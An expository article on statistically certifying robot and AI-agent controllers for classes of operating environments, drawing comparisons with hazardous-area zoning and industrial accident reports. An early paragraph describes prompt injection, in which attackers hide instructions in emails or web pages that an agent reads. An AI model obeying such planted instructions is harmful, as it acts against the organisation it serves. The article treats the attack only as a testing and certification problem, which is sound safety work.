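Permissions are the easiest part to define, because an administrator can read them from the settings and software can enforce them. A hypothetical class might allow an office agent to read the company calendar and message staff, acting only on instructions from staff. The agent could not open outside web pages or spend money, and it would stop for approval after 20 actions. Each of these limits is more exact than a yard manager's estimate of how crowded a doorway is. Permissions also restrict the harm an agent can do, so a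 certifier could use them as SORA uses population density. It could set a stricter failure limit for an agent that can transfer money than for one that drafts letters.

An administrator who can switch ten tools on or off can make 1,024 possible sets, and each new tool doubles the number. A tool can also change without the administrator doing anything, for example when a supplier updates a website that the agent uses.

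Tasks are much harder to classify than lighting or rainfall because they have no scale like lux or millimetres. Two requests that differ by one word may need opposite actions. A certifier can group tasks by type, such as booking travel or answering customers, but has little reason to expect the same failure rate throughout a group. Users also change the mix of tasks as they learn what the agent is good at and give it more difficult work.

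Some of the people who supply an agent's inputs may want it to fail. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Unlike the rain a yard robot encounters, these inputs can be chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses, and an attacker who finds a sentence that works can send it thousands of times. The share of such inputs in testing therefore doesn't predict their share in use, so a failure rate averaged over the test means little. A class can exclude all text from outside the organisation, as the office example does, but that also rules out much of the work people want agents for. For a class that admits outside text, the certificate would have to include the agent's failure rate against attackers who keep adapting to it.

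## Testing the controller and issuing a certificate for each class

Once the classes are defined, the certifier has to decide how many trials each one needs and what to write on the certificate.

### What a class certificate has to state

A failure rate means little without a record of what failed, where, and how the tester chose the trials. A certificate for the invented delivery robot might contain these entries:

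| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Controller version | Release 4.2, parameters frozen, ten decisions a second |
| Class | Covered yards, at least 50 lux, crowds on at most 5% of trips |
| Failure | Contact with a person or vehicle, or a parcel not delivered within 20 minutes |
| Limit | 1 trip in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Sampling method | Trips drawn at random from a year of orders at 40 covered yards |
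| Expiry | After two years, or on any change to the controller or the class definition |

The controller's version includes the neural network, how often the controller acts, and how many past observations it receives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that changing either of the last two also changes the system under test.

The certifier has to fix the definition of failure before testing starts. In Jiang and Yang's landing tests, for example, a looser tolerance on touchdown speed could raise the success rate of the same controller.

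At 95% confidence, a controller that exceeds the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. The share of certified controllers that meet the limit can still be lower than 95%. If manufacturers submitted 100 controllers that were all just over the limit, about five would pass, and all of their certificates would be wrong.

Testers can sample randomly from past orders only if somebody has kept records. Otherwise, they need a model of how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) presents one for driverless trains. Engineers list the conditions a train may meet, such as bends, signals and weather, and estimate how often each occurs and which depend on others. A program fills in the remaining probabilities and draws test cases from them, so more common situations are tested more often.

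The expiry date resembles the qualified life of equipment in a nuclear plant, but certifiers have no equation for how fast a yard's conditions change, so they set the date by judgement.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "deployment contract" for controllers in industrial plants. The contract specifies the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability and the tolerated chance of a wrong approval. It also names a fallback controller for when the evidence is too weak to decide. It would be sensible for a class certificate to name one too.

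### The number of trials without a failure

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester sets p equal to the limit and wants this chance to be no more than δ, the tolerated risk of passing a bad controller:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

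n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, p is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. The result is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trips without a failure.

For small limits, n is close to 3/p at 95% confidence. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many trips, and the limit of 1 in 100,000 suggested earlier for a yard beside a school would need about 300,000. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trips. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% raises the number from 2,995 to 4,603. The size of the class makes no difference, as long as the tester samples from all of it.

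For a machine that runs continuously, testers count failures per hour or per mile instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. After k failures in T hours, it estimates the rate as (k + 1)/T, so 2,000 hours without a failure gives a central estimate of one failure per 2,000 hours. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate from the same test is about one failure per 670 hours. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical studies of automated vehicles, notes that failure-free testing requires extensive mileage.

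### Twelve certificates that must all be right

Suppose a regulator certifies the robot separately for twelve classes, with 2,995 trips in each. If the robot's failure rate were just over the limit in all twelve, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of classes. Each test then has a tolerated risk of 0.05/12, about 0.42%, and needs 5,478 trips. Twelve classes need 65,736 trips in total, compared with 35,940 without the correction. The correction is valid even if the results in different classes are related, for instance because one faulty camera affects them all.

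A company that will run the robot in all twelve classes has a reason to want the joint guarantee, but the manager of a single covered yard only cares whether the certificate for covered yards is right.

### When some trials fail

A test that allows no failures also turns away good controllers. The invented robot fails on 0.02% of trips in covered yards, a fifth of the limit, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 2,995 trips without failing. Allowing a few failures helps, at the price of a longer test:

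| Failures allowed | Trips needed | Chance that the invented robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 93% |

In every row, a robot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The tester has to choose the row in advance.

After k failures in N independent trials, a probability distribution can describe what the tester knows about the safe fraction q, the share of all such trials that would succeed. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use

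q ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1)

The Beta distribution used here is a curve between 0 and 1 whose height at q is proportional to q^(N−k−1) × (1 − q)^k. Its mean is (N − k)/(N + 1). With no failures, the probability that q is below 1 − p is (1 − p)^N, which gives the formula for n. With one or more failures, the distribution gives the trip numbers in the table.

Tabbara and colleagues tested a simulated car overtaking another on a highway with oncoming traffic. A simple controller that ignored the other vehicles crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Adding a learned safety filter that took over when danger was near reduced this to 4%, or two runs. For two failures in 50, the distribution is Beta(48, 3), and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 12%. *Physical AI* calculates that even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval for the success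 rate is only 83.2%.

Jiang and Yang assume that every success rate is equally likely before testing, which gives Beta(N − k + 1, k + 1). This in effect adds one success to the record, which hardly matters after thousands of trials.

### Trials that repeat each other

All these formulas assume independent trials, but trials in robot tests often aren't independent. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) ran one controller on a real robot arm five times from each of 27 combinations of starting position and goal. The five results for each combination were identical, so the 135 trials gave only as much information as 27. If such a test had no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.2% counting all 135 trials, but 10.5% counting 27.

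A tester could make the same mistake with the delivery robot by running 2,995 trips along one route in one week. The robot might pass the same forklift bay every time and never drive onto a different kind of floor. The sample needs to include many yards, days and routes. *Physical AI* also warns that trials may be related because they share an operator or equipment. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends that, where engineers can identify a common cause of failures, they split the data by that cause and estimate each part separately.

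### Checking the results during the test

Jiang and Yang's approve, reject or continue rule lets testers stop as soon as the answer is clear. In their experiment, the controller had to land safely at least 95% of the time. The tester would approve it if the probability of meeting that requirement reached 0.95 and reject it if the probability fell to 0.05. The tester could decide at any point from the 30th landing to the 100th.

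They applied the rule to twelve frozen controllers from two reinforcement-learning methods, rejecting nine, approving one, and leaving two undecided. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A tester who only compared that rate with the 95% requirement would have approved it, but the probability that its true rate was at least 95% was only 0.57. The approved controller succeeded 99% of the time, and for it that probability was 0.96. After 100 landings, the rule permits approval only if at most one has failed.

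Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule would approve a bad controller. Repeated checking gives a bad controller more chances to pass by luck. A direct calculation shows that a controller just under the 95% requirement has about an 8% chance of approval at some point in the 100 landings, although a reader might infer 5% from the approval threshold.

#### Evidence that stays valid at any time

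Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a method that allows continuous checking. An e-value is a score that measures the evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that some unwanted event has a probability of at least α. In their worked example, α is 10%:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each step without the event, the tester multiplies it by 1.05.
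3. After each step with the event, the tester multiplies it by 0.55.
4. If the score reaches 20, the tester rejects the hypothesis.

If the event has a 10% probability, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

The score needs 62 clean steps to reach 20, whereas a fixed-length test that allows no failures would need 29. For the delivery robot's limit of 1 in 1,000, a score built the same way needs 5,993 clean trips, about twice the 2,995 in the fixed-length test, and each failure adds about 1,385 more. The advantage is that the tester can carry on after a failure without planning a new test. A more aggressive multiplier shortens a clean test, but each failure then lowers the score more. At the extreme, the method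 becomes the fixed-length test, in which a single failure reduces the score to zero.

Trakas and colleagues used e-values to certify safety margins while a simulated robot drove through a maze. A filter corrected the robot's actions when a model predicted too little clearance from an obstacle, and an extra margin allowed for errors in the model. Larger margins are safer but slow the robot down, so the method searched for the smallest margin that the error had at most a 30% chance of exceeding at any step. In one setting, the best version used 52% of the maximum margin on average and finished in 51.3 seconds, compared with 54.4 seconds at the maximum margin. Its risk stayed at or below 30% in every run. With two existing methods, which control only the long-run average, the risk exceeded 30% at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

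A 30% limit is far looser than anyone would accept for collisions with people. The certificate also shows only that the risk was below the limit at some time during the test, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore certified each margin at 25% or lower, leaving a buffer for later increases. The buffer is enough only if engineers know a bound on how much the risk can rise as conditions change.

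### Ways to reduce the number of trials

Testing twelve classes takes 65,736 trips, so a manufacturer has a strong incentive to find cheaper evidence. Each cheaper method replaces some of those trips with an assumption.

#### Sharing evidence between classes

A hierarchical model treats the failure rates in different classes as draws from one common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the results and uses it as the starting point for estimating each class's rate. The more the rates vary between classes, the more each estimate depends on that class's own trials rather than on results from the others.

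If the results from eleven classes are worth 1,000 failure-free trips in the twelfth, the tester needs 1,995 trips there instead of 2,995. This assumes that nobody has a prior reason to expect the twelfth class to be different. If it is different, and the failure rate there is just over the limit, the robot has a 14% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 5% for the full test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a cruder form of sharing in its summary charts, adding up the successes and failures from several robot tasks as if they were one task. That is reasonable for an overall score, but a certifier who did it would lose the distinction between classes.

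*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. In its numerical example, an automated car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. Many starting distributions fit these beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable one.

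On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, the winter evidence raises confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. This reduces the summer testing needed only modestly, even though the assessor already believes a good deal about both seasons. The reduction also depends on knowing which environment is milder, which is often uncertain for a learned controller.

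#### Simulated trials

A simulator can run millions of trips, but its failure rate may differ from the real one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot arms, corrects for this with a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs a small random sample of situations both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The estimate is then

real rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

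The paper calculates a confidence interval for each of the two terms and adds the intervals. The result is valid even if the simulator is inaccurate, provided the paired situations are a random sample of the ones that matter.

Pairing real trials with simulated ones works well when failures are common, as they are in most robot experiments, but not for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the delivery robot fails on exactly 0.02% of simulated trips. The real robot then meets the limit if it fails where the simulated one succeeds on at most 0.08% of trips. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,744 paired trips without such a disagreement, more than the 2,995 real trips that would be enough without a simulator. To use fewer real trips at such a low limit, the certifier has to trust the simulator on other grounds, such as a physical analysis of its errors.

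#### Reweighting old results

Testers who have recorded results by type of situation can also estimate the failure rate in a new place by changing the weights in the failure-rate sum, as with the two invented sites. This assumes that each type has the same failure rate in the new place as in the tests. Wiesbrock recommends dividing types until the failure rate is roughly uniform within each, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically in practice.

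Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 10% of the robot's test trips were after dark, but 40% of trips in a new class are. Each dark trip then gets a weight of 4, and each daylight trip a weight of 2/3. The usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,500 for 3,000 such trips. If the controller itself changes the mix of conditions, the tester may not know the right weights.

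#### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can cover every condition in a range, including ones that no test would reach. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. From a speed of v metres per second it stops within

d = 0.5v + v²/4 metres

The robot's stopping distance is 2 metres at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and less at lower speeds. If the robot always detects a stationary obstacle at least 3 metres away, it can stop in time. The proof depends on the floor providing enough grip for that braking and on the camera detecting the obstacle. A neural network performs the detection, which the proof does not cover.

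Engineers can extend such proofs to more complicated movement with reachability analysis, which calculates every state from which failure is unavoidable. Tabbara and colleagues note that the computation required by traditional methods grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their highway example has ten variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁰ points. They approximated the calculation with a neural network, but this removed the guarantee that it was correct, so they used statistical tests to check the result. In a class certificate, proof is therefore most useful for simple parts of the machine, such as braking or a speed limiter.

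#### Allowing for the worst nearby mix

A certifier can also cover sites whose mix differs somewhat from the tested one. If no kind of situation is more than r times as common at a site as it was in the tests, every weight in the failure-rate sum is at most r times larger, so

site failure rate ≤ r × tested failure rate

To cover every site with r up to 2, the tester certifies the robot to half the limit, which takes 5,990 failure-free trips instead of 2,995. The certificate then holds for the worst mix in that range, and the tester doesn't need to identify that mix.

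Like reweighting, this assumes that the failure rate for each kind of situation stays the same, and it doesn't protect against situations missing from the tests. The operator must also be able to check r, for example by counting crowds at the doorway.

### Keeping stress tests out of the failure rate

*DEPLOY-RL* separates the search for faults from the measurement of the failure rate. Jang and colleagues applied the method to simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The search looks for combinations of disturbances, such as sensor noise and delay, near the border between safe and unsafe operation, and favours those likely to occur in use. A separate program then predicts from the results whether the controller is safe enough to use.

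To decide how far to trust the predictions, Jang and colleagues used conformal prediction, a way of turning a program's past errors into a margin for its next prediction:

1. They trained 500 other controllers and ran the search on each.
2. They ran each controller on fresh scenarios in the contracted mix, which was 70% normal operation and 30% stress. A controller that failed on more than 5% of these counted as unsafe.
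3. For each controller, they recorded how far the program had underestimated the danger.
4. They sorted the 500 errors from smallest to largest and took the 451st as the margin.
5. For a new controller, they added the margin to the predicted risk. They approved the controller if the total was at most 5%, rejected it if the prediction alone was above 5%, and otherwise used a conventional controller.

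The method requires the new controller to be exchangeable with the other 500, meaning it could equally well have been any one of them. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 10%.

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, 4.4% of the controllers they approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best existing method. They reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers, compared with 79.8%, and their search took 152 simulated runs per controller instead of 320.

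The guarantee limits only the share of all submitted controllers that are both unsafe and approved. If a certifier approved a fifth of them, up to half of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the 10% limit. The 500 controllers came from one training program with varied settings, so the guarantee would not extend to a rival manufacturer's design, which would not be exchangeable with them. The guarantee also applies only to the contracted mix of conditions. When conditions differed from that mix by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%.

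### When past data no longer predict failures

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows how badly a certificate for power grids can fail after conditions change. Grid operators check that the network could lose any one line without overloading another. Fully calculating the effects of every possible outage is slow, so they use a quick approximate score to decide which outages to skip. Manoharan tested a certificate for this shortcut. The certificate was a threshold on the score, calibrated on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload.

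When Manoharan raised the load on three public test networks, the certificate held on one. On the other two, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages caused an overload. On the largest network, every outage in one group caused an overload, but the score predicted no overload for 97% of them. Adjusting the threshold could not fix this because the dangerous outages had the same scores as the safe ones.

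Manoharan then tested a change in conditions caused by a new controller. The old controller shared out generation in proportion, while the new one minimised cost without accounting for outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Among the outages skipped under the old certificate, the share was 16.6%, slightly over the limit. This effect was much milder than that of the extra load. The new controller was an optimisation program with written rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

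The proposed remedy is to run the full calculation on a random sample of outages in each period and set the threshold again from the results. By the formula for n, a sample of at least 15 skipped outages with no overloads supports a limit of 15% at 90% confidence. After the change of controller, the remedy kept the overload rate among skipped outages to 4.3%, but it required running 84% of the full calculations. A grid operator can check an outage on a computer without causing one, whereas a yard operator has to send out the robot to get a fresh sample.

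### Choosing tests after seeing the results

The formulas are also valid only if the tester planned the test before seeing any results. Otherwise, a manufacturer can make a robot that exceeds the limit more likely to pass, without falsifying any trips. A robot just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 2,995-trip test. If the manufacturer may repeat the test until the robot passes, the chance of passing within five attempts is 23%. If it trains ten versions, all just over the limit, and submits each one, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, assuming their results are independent.

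Discarding failures has a similar effect. A tester might decide that one collision was the forklift driver's fault and should not count. If the tester can always find a reason to exclude one failure, a robot just over the limit passes a test that supposedly allows no failures 20% of the time.

Redrawing the class is harder to recognise as a problem, because certifiers have good reasons to revise their classes. Suppose the robot fails twice in covered yards, both times on a sloping floor, and the certifier then excludes sloping floors from the class. The remaining trips contain no failures only because the certifier chose the new boundary to exclude them, so the narrower class has to be tested on new trips.

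The certifier can prevent most of this by requiring the manufacturer to register the version, the class, the failure definition and the number of trips before testing, and to report every attempt. If the manufacturer wants up to five attempts, dividing δ by five keeps the overall risk at 5%.

### A bad corner inside a good average

A sound test can still produce a misleading certificate if failures are concentrated in one part of the class, as with the crowded doorway. *ChunkTrust* (2026) presents a method for deciding how many planned actions a robot arm should carry out before planning again. Across 2,000 simulated runs, the method raised the overall success rate from 56.7% to 63.5%, but lowered it on nine of the 50 tasks. The new rate was 73.1% in easy settings and 53.9% in hard ones.

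A test may also include too few trips in such a corner to measure the failure rate there. Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips use a narrow loading ramp. A test of 2,995 trips would include about 30 on the ramp. Even if all 30 succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on it is below 9.5%.

Certifying the ramp to the same limit would take 2,995 trips on the ramp alone. The certificate could instead list the number of trips and the failure bound for each important part of the class, which would require less testing. A manager whose yard has a busy ramp could then see how little evidence there is about the ramp.

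## Assigning sites to classes, and the evidence on misclassification

A class certificate protects people only if the site where the controller is used belongs to that class. The hypothetical delivery robot is certified for covered yards, a class with set requirements for the roof, walls, lighting and crowds. If an assessor records an open yard as covered (under-classification), people there face eight times the permitted failure rate. If the assessor records a covered yard as open (over-classification), the site loses a robot it could have used safely.

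### From a survey to a class

An assessor could take a yard through the same steps as a chemical works:

1. Survey the whole route at the times when the robot will run.
2. Compare the yard with published examples of typical yards, or calculate where no example fits.
3. Record the class, the measurements and the boundaries on a drawing that staff can carry around the yard.
4. Have a second competent person check the result before the first delivery.
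5. Review the class at set intervals, and after any change to the building, the traffic or the route.

The survey has to happen on site, because drawings can mislead. Ennis's *20 Years of DSEAR* reviews two decades of the British rules on explosive atmospheres from a safety consultant's viewpoint. It describes a pump room for extremely flammable solvents where no air flowed through, even though the room had two extractor fans, one as a backup, which is good ventilation on paper. The room had no air inlet, and the suction made the door hard to open.

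Some conditions take longer to survey than others. An assessor can measure a yard's lighting in an evening, but measuring how often crowds affect trips takes longer. The class allows crowds on at most 5% of trips. To show with 95% confidence that a yard is below that limit, the assessor has to watch at least 59 trips, and 59 are enough only if none is crowded. A yard with crowds on 2% of trips belongs in the class but would pass that test only 30% of the time, so the assessor would normally plan a longer count. The trips also need to cover different shifts and seasons.

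Ennis considers direct comparison with a published example the simplest way to classify a hazardous area, but the example has to suit the site. *How big should Zones be, if there at all?* (Swords and Oseman, 2018) describes drug and food factories where small solvent vessels, of one or two cubic metres, vent into the production room. Assessors often copied an example from an international standard and drew a Zone 1 three metres around the vent, which put practically the whole room in Zone 1. Under a German regulation for filling storage tanks, a typical solvent of this kind needs a zone that wide only if the tank fills at about 450 cubic metres an hour. The small vessels rarely fill at more than 15 cubic metres an hour.

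Swords and Oseman also point out that if the Zone 1 classification had been right, the room would have been unfit to work in, which could have alerted the assessors. Zone 1 implies that the air regularly becomes explosive in normal work, and an explosive concentration is several orders of magnitude above the levels that workers are allowed to breathe. A yard assessor can look for similar contradictions, such as a puddle in the middle of a yard recorded as covered.

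If no example fits, the assessor has to calculate. For hazardous areas, the most elaborate option is computer simulation of the airflow, which Ennis would use only as a last resort because it is complex and expensive. For a yard, the assessor might only need to use the shift times and delivery schedule to estimate the share of trips that meet a crowd.

Reviews need fixed dates as well as triggers. Reupke and Zeeuwen, in *Area Classification as a Tool for Risk Assessment*, recommend revisiting a classification periodically even when nobody thinks it needs revision, because staff may change how they carry out a procedure without documenting it. A yard's failure count can also prompt a review. Suppose the operator reopens the classification if the robot fails twice in its first 500 trips at a new site. A yard that is really open would trigger a review 91% of the time, and a covered one about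 0.5% of the time. The operator has to count each yard's failures separately, since one bad yard can go unnoticed in the fleet's total.

### Who should decide

The site operator knows things that a visitor could miss, such as which lamp keeps failing or which door the staff prop open in summer. The operator also gains if the site is assigned a milder class. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented figures, suppose that a robot making 10,000 trips a year saves the operator £6,000 compared with manual delivery, and that each failure does £500 of damage.

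| True class of the yard | Expected failures a year | Net result for everyone | Net result for an operator who pays a quarter of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2 | £5,000 gain | £5,750 gain |
| Open | 80 | £34,000 loss | £4,000 loss |

When all the damage is counted, using the robot in a doubtful yard is worthwhile only if the chance that the yard is open is below about 13%. An operator who pays for only a quarter of the damage would gain on average as long as that chance was below 59%. Even an operator who reports measurements honestly might therefore accept weak evidence that the yard is covered.

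Using an outside consultant removes some of this bias, but only if the consultant is competent and has no reason to please the client. Ennis describes a large company whose outsourced assessments went from a facilities manager to a fire protection company and then to a former firefighter working alone. The firefighter used a tick-box form that missed several significant problems, and a competent person had to redo the work. In Ennis's experience, assessments by a company's own staff were no more reliable, and some were dangerous. Smaller companies often gave the job to a safety manager with a general qualification and no training in chemical engineering.

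No formal qualification for these assessments existed when Ennis wrote. Ennis wants only suitably qualified and experienced people to do them, preferably with a degree in chemical engineering. But Ennis doubts that anyone could run a single qualification for so many industries at reasonable cost. Yards vary less than chemical processes, so a short course with a practical test might be enough to qualify assessors for most yards.

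An operator who can choose the assessor can keep trying assessors until one gives the desired answer. If each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an open yard, an operator who tries up to three has a 27% chance of getting it passed.

The operator could reasonably survey the site and propose a class. The operator could adopt a more severe class without approval, but a milder one would need confirmation from someone whom the operator can't select or dismiss and who sees any earlier assessments of the same yard. Where a failure could do little harm, the operator's declaration alone might be enough, as it is for some safety objectives in low-risk drone flights.

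### Errors in both directions under the British rules

Ennis reports both kinds of misclassification. In one case, an assessor drew a Zone 1 extending three metres around the vent of a 30,000-litre diesel tank that supplied a site's vehicles, and a Zone 2 extending five metres around the wall that would contain a spill. The Zone 2 crossed the main road through the site. Diesel's flash point is above 56 °C, so it does not give off enough vapour to ignite at British air temperatures. In Ennis's view, the tank needed no zones.

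Part of the confusion came from a change in labelling. Older rules on chemical labels capped the mildest category of flammable liquid at 55 °C, which excluded diesel. Newer rules raised the limit to 60 °C, which included it. The labels have nothing to do with hazardous zones, but many organisations concluded that they now had to zone their diesel, and at least one well-known supplier of fuel pumps spread this mistake. Environment classes for robots could cause similar errors if they shared names with categories from another scheme, such as "covered" in a building code.

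Ennis's examples of missed hazards are more worrying. One company had installed a large dust filter without an explosion relief panel, a weak section that opens to release the pressure of a blast. The company maintained that its dust could not explode, but a laboratory test showed that it could, and the company fitted a panel. At another company, which handled solvents, staff did the assessment themselves and did not properly define how far the zones extended. An inspector issued a formal notice requiring improvement.

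The examples show how such errors arise but not how often, because Ennis does not report how many assessments were reviewed or what share were wrong. A consultant is also more likely to be called to sites with problems, and has a commercial interest in clients using specialists. Compliance was generally better in the oil and petrochemical industries than in small companies outside them, which suggests that a regulator should expect more mistakes at small sites with one general safety manager. Delivery robots will work at many such sites.

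### When competent assessors disagree

Misclassification is harder to recognise when people disagree on the correct class, as they often do for hazardous areas. *Hazardous Area Classification Methodology Comparison* (2025) describes three main documents an analyst can choose from, two American and one international, which use different methods and distances.

*Area classification for explosive atmospheres* (Tommasini, Pons and Palamara, 2013) applies two of the competing approaches to the same outdoor leak of compressed gas. The American document NFPA 497 puts the edge of Zone 2 at 4.57 metres over a wide range of pressures. An Italian guide uses a formula based on the size of the hole, the pressure and the properties of the gas. For methane leaking through a hole of about two square millimetres, the formula gives one metre at the lowest pressure and three metres at the highest. The formula,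 which Tommasini and colleagues had helped to develop, agreed fairly well with measurements of a real natural gas release. The American method needs less calculation and leaves a larger safety margin, but the operator may have to buy protected equipment for a larger area.

Estimates of the gas cloud's volume can vary far more. *Hazardous Area Classification using Quadvent* (Ivings and Goff, 2018) considers a small leak from an outdoor gas pipe at ten times atmospheric pressure. The formula in the 2009 edition of the British and European standard gave a cloud of 93.9 cubic metres. Quadvent, a program developed by HSE's laboratory, gave 0.002 cubic metres, about 47,000 times less. A cloud below 0.1 cubic metres normally counts as negligible and needs no protected equipment, so the two results lead to different decisions. The laboratory sells Quadvent, but published tests support its model of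 gas jets. The next edition, in 2015, replaced the formula with a graphical method. Britain voted against it, partly because the method could underestimate the hazard in some circumstances.

Even with a better formula, someone still has to choose the hole size. In an example with indoor hydrogen pipes, Ivings and Goff obtained a negligible zone for a hole of 0.25 square millimetres and a full Zone 2 for a hole of 2.5 square millimetres. The petroleum industry assumes much larger holes than the gas industry. According to Ennis, some of the leak frequencies assessors use come from 1960s and 1970s data. However, the Energy Institute's *A risk-based approach to hazardous area classification* (2016) revised its hole sizes using an HSE database of more recent releases.

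Even the zone numbers mean different things in different countries. Swords and Oseman compare how much of the time an explosive atmosphere must be present for a place to count as Zone 0. The Dutch guideline sets the threshold at 10% of operating time, while the German one requires more than 50%, so a place with gas present 20% of the time is in Zone 0 in the Netherlands and Zone 1 in Germany.

| What the assessor has to classify | Stricter result | Milder result | Compared by |
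|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor methane leak, edge of Zone 2 | 4.57 m | about 1 to 3 m | Tommasini and colleagues |
| Small leak from an outdoor gas pipe, cloud volume | 93.9 m³ | 0.002 m³ | Ivings and Goff |
| Filling point of a liquefied gas tank, radius of Zone 1 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Ennis |
| Drain under a liquefied gas tank | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Ennis |
| Gas present 20% of the time | Zone 0 | Zone 1 | Swords and Oseman |

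An assessor can't avoid these conflicts by always following the guidance for a particular industry. For liquefied gas tanks, the industry's guidance is the milder at the filling point and the stricter at the drain. Neither the international standard nor the American documents are consistently more cautious. Tommasini and colleagues note that if ventilation is strong and reliable, a leak expected in normal operation can give no hazardous zone under the international standard, whereas the American documents would have a Zone 1. With poor ventilation, the international standard can put a rarer leak in Zone 1 or even Zone 0, whereas the American documents would have a Zone 2.

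These studies compare methods on paper. None had several assessors classify the same plant, so they don't provide a rate of disagreement in practice. A robot certifier could measure this rate before issuing any certificates by asking ten assessors to classify the same 30 yards independently. If they often disagreed about the walls but never about the roof, the certifier would know to rewrite the part of the definition that covers walls.

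### What accident investigations found

If wrong classifications cause explosions, accident reports should contain examples. Several reports by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, describe gas, vapour or dust reaching unsuitable electrical equipment, but they seldom establish that the equipment ignited it.

The CSB's *Mixing and Heating a Flammable Liquid in an Open Top Tank* (2007) describes the closest case, a 2006 fire at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois. A tank of solvent overheated and boiled, probably because a temperature controller malfunctioned. Vapour spilled over the top and spread along the floor from the mixing room into the adjacent area, where it probably ignited. The fire killed a delivery driver who had just walked in. The mixing room met the federal rules for electrical equipment in hazardous locations,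 but the adjacent area did not, and it contained unprotected motors, circuits and a forklift truck. Investigators couldn't tell which of them ignited the vapour. The CSB put more weight on the tank's missing controls, such as a high-temperature alarm and adequate ventilation, which would have kept the vapour out of the adjacent area. It did not conclude that anyone had drawn the boundary of the hazardous area in the wrong place.

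A more direct allegation of misclassification followed a 2019 explosion at AB Specialty Silicones, also in Illinois. A worker probably added the wrong ingredient to a tank, which released hydrogen, and the explosion killed four people. The US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), proposed penalties of about $1.6 million. According to CBRNE Central, OSHA alleged in its citations that the company had wrongly classified the area where the explosion probably began. OSHA itself announced that electrical equipment in the production area was not approved for hazardous locations. But the CSB could not identify the ignition source, and its candidates included the electrical equipment, a dropped tool, static electricity and mobile phones. After a drum of the same product exploded in 2014, the company had concluded that the space above the liquid contained hydrogen,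 which would have been a good reason to review the area's classification.

*Area Zoning, its role in a Risk-Based Process Safety Program* (Garner, Cox and colleagues, 2017) describes two dust explosions, one involving a wrong classification and the other a correct classification that nobody acted on. At an American factory making rubber parts for drug delivery, the company had switched to a polyethylene powder to stop the rubber sticking. In its safety review of the new material, the company relied on findings from four years earlier and did not recognise that the dust could explode. Powder collected above a suspended ceiling, where several inspectors missed it, including state officials two months before the accident. The explosion in 2003 killed six people. Under the US electrical code, most of the space above the ceiling would have been Zone 21 or 22, but the lights and wiring there were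 ordinary. The US Chemical Safety Board considered four possible ignition sources, three of them involving electrical equipment, but could not determine which one caused the explosion.

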